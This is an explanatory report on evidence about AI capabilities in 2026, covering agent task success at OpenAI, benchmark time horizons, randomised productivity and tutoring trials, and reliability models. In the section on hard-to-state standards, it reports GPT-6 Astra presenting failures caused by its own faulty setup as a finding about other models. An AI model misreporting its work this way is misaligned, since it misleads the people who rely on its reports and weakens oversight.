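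Other results have needed far more computation. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The effort took about 88 hours, according to The Next Web. That amounts to about a century of agent time. By contrast, Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. AI systems can therefore produce new mathematics without huge amounts of computation, but laboratories have used it for at least some of the hardest problems.

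### What users of public models can expect

Most of these results came from models that the public could not use, and the people running them were often expert mathematicians. But some came from public models. Monash Lens reported that Alpöge used Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, for the Jacobian counterexample. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest networks that connect a set of points. They verified and simplified the work, but said that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with very little intellectual help from them.

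Subscribers can therefore sometimes get research-level ideas from a product, at least when they know enough to ask a precise question and check the answer. The ability to check matters most, because a 6% success rate is excellent for a laboratory that can automatically discard the other 94% but would be useless to a customer who gets one answer to a legal question and can't check it. The mathematical results are weak evidence about how reliable the same models would be for that customer.

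Even in mathematics, claims of new results can be wrong when they aren't properly checked. In October 2025, OpenAI said GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. ZURB recounts that the claim was discredited within days, after Bloom, who maintains the database of those problems, looked into it. Binder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the problems were also obscure. Ten solved problems may represent less progress than one important one, so Binder argues for weighing results by importance instead of counting them.

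### Fields where checking is slow

Most other sciences have no equivalent of a proof checker. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 molecules overnight and a laboratory can test ten a week. Testing them all would take almost two years, and another 1,000 molecules would only lengthen the queue. But if AI chose better candidates, so that two in a hundred worked instead of one, the laboratory would make discoveries twice as fast without running more experiments.

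In fields where ideas are slow to test, AI's value depends heavily on judging which ones are worth testing, and METR found models weaker on open-ended work that needs judgement than on checkable tasks. Reliable simulations or automated laboratories could make checking faster. Without them, the speed of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon AI will produce new medicines, because researchers still have to wait for the results of clinical trials in patients.

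## How often agents finish real work assigned to them

Someone who assigns an agent a job at work usually needs that particular job done, and can't discard failures as a laboratory with a proof checker can. The most detailed record of how often agents finish such jobs comes from OpenAI, which studied the coding agents its own researchers use. In October 2026, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

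### OpenAI's record of its own staff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses tasks from logs of ordinary work rather than tasks written for a test. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and used an AI classifier to look for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

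OpenAI published new results on 18 November, under the same title but with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. Differences in task length probably can't explain this gap. If success falls with length as it does between the two October figures, the serving tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks to account for it. The kind of task therefore seems to matter more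 than its length when a researcher is deciding what to delegate.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias these rates. Suppose the classifier can't tell what happened in 30 of every 100 tasks, and agents succeed on 46% of the other 70. The true rate could then be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. If researchers who give up on an agent often just close the session, leaving no clear record of failure, the lower half of that range seems more likely to me.

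Counting only unaided work understates how much agents finish, because it leaves out tasks they completed with some help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails most day-long tasks when left alone can still meet that definition, because it allows for supervision.

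#### Changes in what people delegate

The success rates at least doubled in seven months, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones would succeed half the time if researchers assigned equal numbers of each. If they grew more confident and made three-quarters of the tasks unfamiliar, its success rate would drop to 35%. The rate would rise instead if they learned to avoid tasks that agents handle badly.

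OpenAI's September report suggests that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time. If so, the rise in success rates understates how much the agents improved. But high-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output, so a 46% success rate on delegated tasks doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of AI research.

#### Why people use agents that often fail

Suppose a three-hour task takes 15 minutes to explain to an agent and 15 minutes to check. At a 46% success rate, delegating it saves 53 minutes on average, even if failed attempts are worthless. At 25%, it saves 15 minutes. But if checking takes 90 minutes, delegating at a 46% success rate wastes 22 minutes on average. An agent's value therefore depends almost as much on how easy its work is to check as on how often it succeeds.

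At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth just over $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though a shift to more expensive models may explain part of the rise. A survey also asked researchers, hypothetically, what they would sacrifice to keep the best coding agents. The median answers were 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These answers are good evidence that agents are useful, but they don't show how much agents speed up research.

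### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam compared these records with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. He converted models' scores on the Epoch index into METR time horizons at 80% success, meaning the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He then estimated the same horizon from companies' records of their own work. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's records, which Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

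The ratios were even larger for *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very rapid AI progress. It implied horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that the forecasters had no records of real work when they built their models and should now update their forecasts. He doesn't accuse them of carelessness.

Naam also gives a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records and 177 times the one in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The similarity between the two companies' results is some evidence that a quirk in OpenAI's classifier does not explain them.

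#### How 46% success can mean a 12-minute horizon

The twelve-minute figure is compatible with agents finishing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, as METR's logistic curve shows. The table below shows that curve fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with task lengths set to 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
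| Slope, β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It is so short because the success rate now falls slowly as tasks get longer. Agents still finish many long tasks, but they finish four out of five only when the tasks are very short.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In the fitted curves, it increased by only three minutes from March to October. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's estimate of 3.6 months. So agents doing real work quickly got better at completing long tasks some of the time, but hardly improved at completing short ones reliably.

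The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones, because they come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those it was fitted to. If agents had finished 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would grow by only about six minutes. Showing that reliability has stalled would require data on short tasks.

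#### Errors in the conversion

Naam's comparison relies on a rough conversion of index scores into hours, but the conversion would have to be badly wrong to produce a 33-fold gap. When the index launched, five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points, which is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

METR's direct measurements also point to a large gap. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Toby Ord in which the 80% horizon is roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon. By that ratio, the 80% horizon would be nearly seven hours, about the same as the horizon Naam derived for OpenAI's models from their index scores.

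Another objection is that OpenAI's and Google's records don't show what the best agents can do, because Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam criticises it for that. But Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by only five points on the index, which would account for one of the five doublings.

#### Impossible tasks and missing background

Some real requests are impossible to fulfil. A researcher may ask an agent to find the cause of a crash whose logs no longer exist, or to make a program faster than the hardware allows. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete no more than 80% of them.

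Even if only 15% of the tasks at each length were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 33 minutes in October instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be almost 80 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but even at 30%, a benchmark horizon of six or seven hours would be about five times as long as the horizon on real work.

Background knowledge could explain much of the rest. Unlike METR's tasks, requests at work are often written for someone who already knows the project. METR times skilled newcomers, so if an OpenAI researcher could do a job in 12 minutes but a newcomer would need an hour, METR would call it a one-hour task. Classifying such jobs by the researcher's time would make the agents' horizon look five times shorter than METR's method would.

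A fivefold difference in human times and a twofold effect from impossible tasks would together shrink the gap from 33 times to about three. Nobody has measured either factor in OpenAI's records, so this only shows that differences in definition could account for most of the gap. Naam is right that people shouldn't use benchmark horizons to predict which jobs an agent will finish at work. But his ratio doesn't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate the models' abilities, because an agent that fails because it lacks background information might succeed if someone supplied it.

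### Tests built from paid work

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by turning real jobs into tests, with the same materials and standards for every model. The results depend greatly on what counts as success.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders applied the rubric they would use for a human employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it.

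A score of 65% is further from acceptable work than it sounds. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 90% per requirement, it meets all ten 35% of the time, and at 99%, it does so 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and the ones that models miss may be the hardest. Still, this example shows how models can improve for years with little effect on how much work people hand over, and then take over a task quite suddenly.

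Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and removed it from the test. If charts had stayed in as a sixth category with full marks, the leaders' average would have been 71% instead of 65%. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always make the models look unready, so the removed tasks deserve as much attention as the score.

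#### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index grades agents on freelance projects, with no partial credit. Foundation's Edge, a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues, gives early results from the index's 240 real projects in 23 fields. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

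These results come from GPT-5's generation of models and are out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch index, about the same as GPT-5's lead over GPT-4, so the 2.5% figure doesn't indicate what the best agents of late 2026 could earn. The results do show that a respectable score on other tests guaranteed little about finishing real work. GPT-5 scored 57% to 58% on a set of cognitive tests covering ten areas, according to the same reader.

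#### GDPval

Models from the same period had much more favourable results on OpenAI's GDPval. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and each requires a finished piece of work, such as a document. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

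Agents did acceptable work on one freelance project in 40, while a model matched experts nearly half the time on GDPval, but the two tests define success differently. In GDPval, a model gets credit if a grader likes its work at least as much as one expert's, even if a client would want changes to both. An agent fails a freelance project if the client wouldn't accept its work. The freelance projects may also have been longer or involved more kinds of files, which would give agents more chances to make a serious mistake.

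Margondai and colleagues trust the trend in GDPval scores more than the scores themselves, partly because the graders often disagreed with one another. Performance roughly tripled between OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models. The researchers also criticise a popular claim that models do such tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. That comparison includes only the cost of running the model, and leaves out the time people spend explaining the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

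### Code that passes the tests

METR found that software maintainers would reject many of the agents' code changes that pass automatic tests. Tests can confirm that a change fixes a bug, but maintainers also have to consider whether it duplicates existing code, whether others will understand it and whether it will make the next change harder. If, for example, 80% of an agent's changes pass the tests but maintainers would accept only half of those, then 40% of its changes are usable.

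Published scores can also be too high because models have already seen the code or because the tests are weak. On the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, models located the faulty files from a written description far more often in the benchmarks' own projects than in others, which suggests that they had memorised some of the code. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that leaked solutions and weak tests inflated success rates severalfold. Even without these problems, maintainers would object to badly organised code, so better benchmarks can close only part of the gap.

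### What agents lack at work

#### Background that nobody wrote down

A colleague asked to "rerun last week's experiment with the new data" may already know which experiment that is, which data are reliable and why the last attempt failed. An agent has to find this in files and messages, or guess.

Agents can do well when they have access to the right information. OpenAI's staff said that coding agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Some failures that look like a lack of ability may therefore happen because agents can't access the information they need. Companies could fix those failures by giving agents better records, except where the knowledge exists only in people's heads.

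#### Standards that are hard to state

Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and asked it to design a new graphic. The model's graphic was cluttered with too much information, whereas Epoch AI's designer made a clean, simple chart. The model didn't infer this standard from the examples. In general, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning from examples.

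In a more worrying failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their limit on generated text so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. Someone reading only the final report could easily have believed it, which makes this kind of mistake harder to catch than a program crash.

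#### Other people

Many jobs involve asking colleagues for information, waiting for a reply and noticing when someone has misunderstood. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 test, simulates a software company in which agents browse the web, write code and talk to simulated colleagues. Margondai and colleagues cite results in which the best agents completed about 30% of the 175 tasks on their own. Newer models would presumably do better, but real colleagues are harder to deal with than simulated ones because they forget things and change their minds.

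The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that even if AI can do every task that someone can specify, people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. Examples include noticing that two teams are solving the same problem or deciding that a project no longer matters. He points out that delegating a task isn't the same as automating it, and that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process they belong to.

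One weakness in Narayanan's argument is that people may become able to specify more of their work, because a capable agent can ask questions until a vague request becomes precise. His claim is hard to test until agents do this well, since any work that AI takes over would show only that the work was specifiable after all. A useful test would be to make a fixed list of such in-between work now and check how much of it agents are doing in two years.

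#### Feedback that comes slowly

Training favours tasks that a computer can mark quickly. In other work, such as choosing a new research direction, success is hard to define and slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Models therefore get less practice at such work than at programming. METR's tests of judgement, in which models lagged behind people, are consistent with this explanation.

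When feedback is slow, each mistake also wastes more work. In an older comparison on machine-learning research problems, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. People apparently made better use of the extra time, perhaps because they learned more from their failed attempts. The longer time horizons METR has since measured suggest that agents have improved at this, but most of the tasks it used let an agent run a check and immediately see whether it has made progress.

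The difference between monitoring and serving code in OpenAI's records may have a similar cause. An agent watching a training run sees new data every few minutes, and a problem often shows up as a sudden change in a number. Code that serves models has to work quickly and correctly under heavy use, and an agent may not be able to reproduce those conditions before handing over the code. If that explanation is right, a realistic test environment for serving code should raise the 25% success rate even without a better model.

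## Trials and surveys of people working with AI

OpenAI's logs record how often agents finish a job, but not what the same researchers would have achieved without them. Comparing heavy and light users of AI doesn't isolate its effect either. Middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor did better in mathematics than similar students who solved fewer. But Barshay (2026) points out in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the keener students may have practised more and would perhaps have scored better anyway.

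A randomised trial removes the choice of whether to use AI by assigning it at random to some tasks, people or classrooms and not others. With enough assignments, the two groups are about equally skilled and motivated and face equally hard work. Any difference in results too large to be due to chance must then come from the AI or something that came with it.

### Developers who were slower and didn't notice

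METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Fixing the list first mattered because people with AI may write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces, which raises the number of lines of code or tasks without getting more done.

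The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had forecast that it would save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. On these figures, a task that needed two hours without AI took 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the developer believed it would have taken almost three hours without it. Outside economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and outside machine-learning specialists 38%.

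Screen recordings partly explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed little help and the AI lacked background that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which AI sped up developers writing a basic web server by 56%. That task required no such background, and the model had probably trained on many similar programs.

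The 2025 trial is out of date as a measure of coding tools, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the developers' estimates and the researchers' measurements still matters, because many surveys ask people for the same kind of estimate.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

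| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw data don't establish that AI sped anyone up. METR thinks that it probably did, and that it saved more time than measured, because random assignment no longer covered all the work. More developers refused to do half their tasks without AI, especially at $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One told METR (2026) that they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

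A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial records a saving of only 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports that AI reduced the time taken by about 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. The comparison is rough, but it supports METR's view that the estimate was lowered by the absence of tasks that developers held back. It also suggests that the true saving was still modest, unless those tasks were very different from the ones developers submitted.

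Time itself had become harder to measure too, because some developers worked on one task while an agent worked on another.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This design measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI. The task also suits agents unusually well because it gives them immediate feedback.

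### Three trials of AI tutors

Education researchers can find a comparison group more easily, because schools can continue their ordinary lessons. They usually report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| Trial | What the AI group received | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | New position of a middle student |
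|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, late 2025 | Eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Gemini | Mathematics test by an outside company | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
| Tennessee, 2024 to 2026 | Practice software with an optional AI tutor | School district's mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | About 53rd percentile |
| University of Maryland, late 2025 | An optional AI assistant for the course | Final grades, sections of the same course | −0.37 | 36th percentile |

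The Sierra Leone results come from Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, half of which used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. The teacher introduced each topic, students worked through it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed it. The interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The AI classrooms also got tablets or computers and a new lesson format, so some of the gain may not be due to Gemini.

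Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is this high partly because typical progress there is slow, at about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. Students who were stronger at the start gained more. A student who started one standard deviation above average gained an estimated 0.45 standard deviations, compared with about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below.

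*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied daily remedial sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Randomly chosen grades practised on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available beside each problem. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds the answer. The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without a tutor. Almost every student used Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

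The Maryland trial involved 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors added an AI assistant to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all courses, they fell by 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90. The university's provost had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

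### Why the tutor results differ

The amount of use explains much of the difference between the two school trials. In Sierra Leone, students used Gemini as part of the lesson, and 69% reached the planned 12 hours. In Tennessee, students had to do the practice but could choose whether to ask the tutor for help. *StudentBench (2026)* describes an experiment that randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or none. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Models can therefore teach well when students work with them.

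Low use can't explain the fall in grades at Maryland, because an unused tool should have no effect. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that about 40% of those had a single session. If the harm came only through use, users' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37 standard deviations, a drop that would take a middle student almost to the bottom of the class.

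Something else must be at least part of the cause. Instructors who had the assistant may have changed how they taught, or chance may have put stricter graders in the AI group, which is a real risk with only 15 instructors on each side. And if grades gave credit for quizzes and assignments, students who handed in less work would have lost marks even if they had learned just as much.

A larger trial avoided some of these problems. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own classes, with technical help, and measured learning with exams taken without AI. Scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis, although the lower ends of the uncertainty intervals are close to zero. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem or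 explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering directly.

This fits the idea that AI helps when a teacher builds it into the course, but doesn't prove it, because the two trials also differed in their subjects, AI models and measures of learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)* gives an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, so the result at Maryland is unusual.

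### What scientists report

Surveys can cover far more kinds of work than trials, but they depend on people's own estimates. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

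To estimate the hours saved, a scientist has to imagine the same week without AI. Developers in METR's 2025 trial made a similar estimate and overestimated AI's benefit by almost 40 percentage points. The seven hours could be similarly inflated, especially because the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A METR (2026) survey shows the same risk. Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey asked about value rather than speed, and its respondents were not the developers in the trial. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

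People are better at reporting what they can see directly, such as how often they use AI or whether untested ideas are piling up. They may still be wrong about the cause of a backlog, since a cut in laboratory funding would also lengthen it. Usage logs don't rely on memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the messages of 1,819 scientists and found that the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to have the output checked or revised.

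Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it gains a little over five.

### How the delay moves to checking and testing

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes 40% of it five times faster. Those four hours shrink to 48 minutes, but the other six stay the same. The job now takes 6.8 hours, or 32% less. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster:

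new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s)

The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit how much time it saves, just as waiting for experiments limits the gain in AI research. If AI makes four hours of a ten-hour job five times faster, the job takes 32% less time. Making those four hours ten times faster would raise the saving only to 36%. The saving can also shrink if AI's work takes longer to check. If two of the other six hours go on checking, and checking takes twice as long, the job takes 8.8 hours and the saving falls from 32% to 12%.

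When new work keeps arriving, speeding up one stage of a process can also create a queue at the next. Programmers might send six code changes a day to reviewers who can handle seven. If AI lets the programmers send nine, they work 50% faster, but the company completes only one more change a day. After four working weeks, 40 changes are waiting for review.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that agents working alone fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Someone has to find those failures, which adds to the work of review. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so the evidence is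 weaker than that from a randomised trial.

A software company's bottleneck may be temporary, because the company can move programmers to reviewing or use AI for a first check. Laboratories have fewer options. About 44% of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

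### Trials of superseded models

Trials take months to run and often months more to publish, so the models they test are usually out of date by the time the results appear. The Maryland assistant used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and its results came out in October 2026. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial, so the result reflects a mix of the two models. Even METR's quick pilot appeared after Anthropic had released two newer versions of Fable.

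Whether an old result still applies depends on what caused it. If unreliable code slowed developers down in early 2025, a better model could reverse the result, and METR's follow-up suggests that this has happened. But a better model doesn't help a student who gets a problem wrong and never asks for help. The product has to change to reach that student, and in 2026 Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically while students practise.

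## Errors, unreliability and incidents in deployed systems

Deployed systems still make mistakes, and a wrong answer often looks just like a correct one, so people spend much of the time AI saves them checking its work. The amount of checking a task needs depends on how often the system fails at it. A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to this because it gives the length of tasks that the model fails half the time.

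### Reliability on shorter tasks

Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Success then declines with task length the way a radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. For a task of length t:

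chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work but only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord explained that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them ruins the whole task.

Turning the formula round gives the longest task an agent can do with a required chance of success, p:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The best model in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and METR measured 15, which is close given how noisy the data were.

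In February 2026, Ord revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting that the original assumption of a constant risk of failure was probably wrong. Another researcher had added a second parameter, k, to the formula, which became 2^(−(t/h)^k). The risk is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. For every AI model METR had tested, k was below 1, at about 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the revised formula.

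The table applies all three to a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the longest that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. The last column uses the slope of GPT-5's curve, 0.81.

| Required success | Constant risk | Falling risk, k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
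| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

All three estimates put the horizon at several hours for 80% reliability, but at 99% the longest is about 17 times the shortest. In the comparison that Ord discusses, the 99% horizon under falling risk was a twentieth of the one from METR's type of curve. This uncertainty matters because much useful work needs 99% reliability. Reducing it would take a lot of testing, since an agent would have to complete about 300 tasks in a row before anyone could be 95% confident that it succeeded more than 99% of the time.

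Agents whose risk of failure falls during a task do better on very long tasks than agents with the same horizon and a constant risk. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant risk would succeed 0.1% of the time, while one with a k of 0.6 would succeed 6% of the time. Humans in METR's data have a k of about 0.37, which gives 20%. This may be because people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 test consistent with this explanation, Vending-Bench, in which every model managing a simple simulated business had some runs that went wrong and never recovered. However, METR's human data mix people of different abilities, which makes success appear to fall more slowly with task length than it does for any one person.

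#### How fast reliability is improving

On benchmark tasks, reliability has improved along with the 50% horizon. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The value of k has hardly changed between model generations, which suggests that developers have lowered the risk of failure by a similar factor on short and long tasks.

If that continues, today's 50% horizon will become the 99% horizon. With a constant risk, this would take about six doublings, or nearly two years at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. With a k of 0.6, it would take about ten doublings, or three years. Ord calculated in 2025 that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take another two years. At the faster recent pace, the same calculation gives one year.

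But these forecasts rest on automatically scored tasks. The 80% horizon estimated from OpenAI's records of its own staff's work barely changed during 2026, so reliability in real work may be improving more slowly.

### Tasks that fail every time

Ord's formula assumes that failure on any task is a matter of chance. If so, over METR's six runs per task, an agent would succeed every time on only 1.6% of the tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on another 1.6%. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of such tasks and failed every time on about another third, with mixed results on the rest. More broadly, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same result on every run, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

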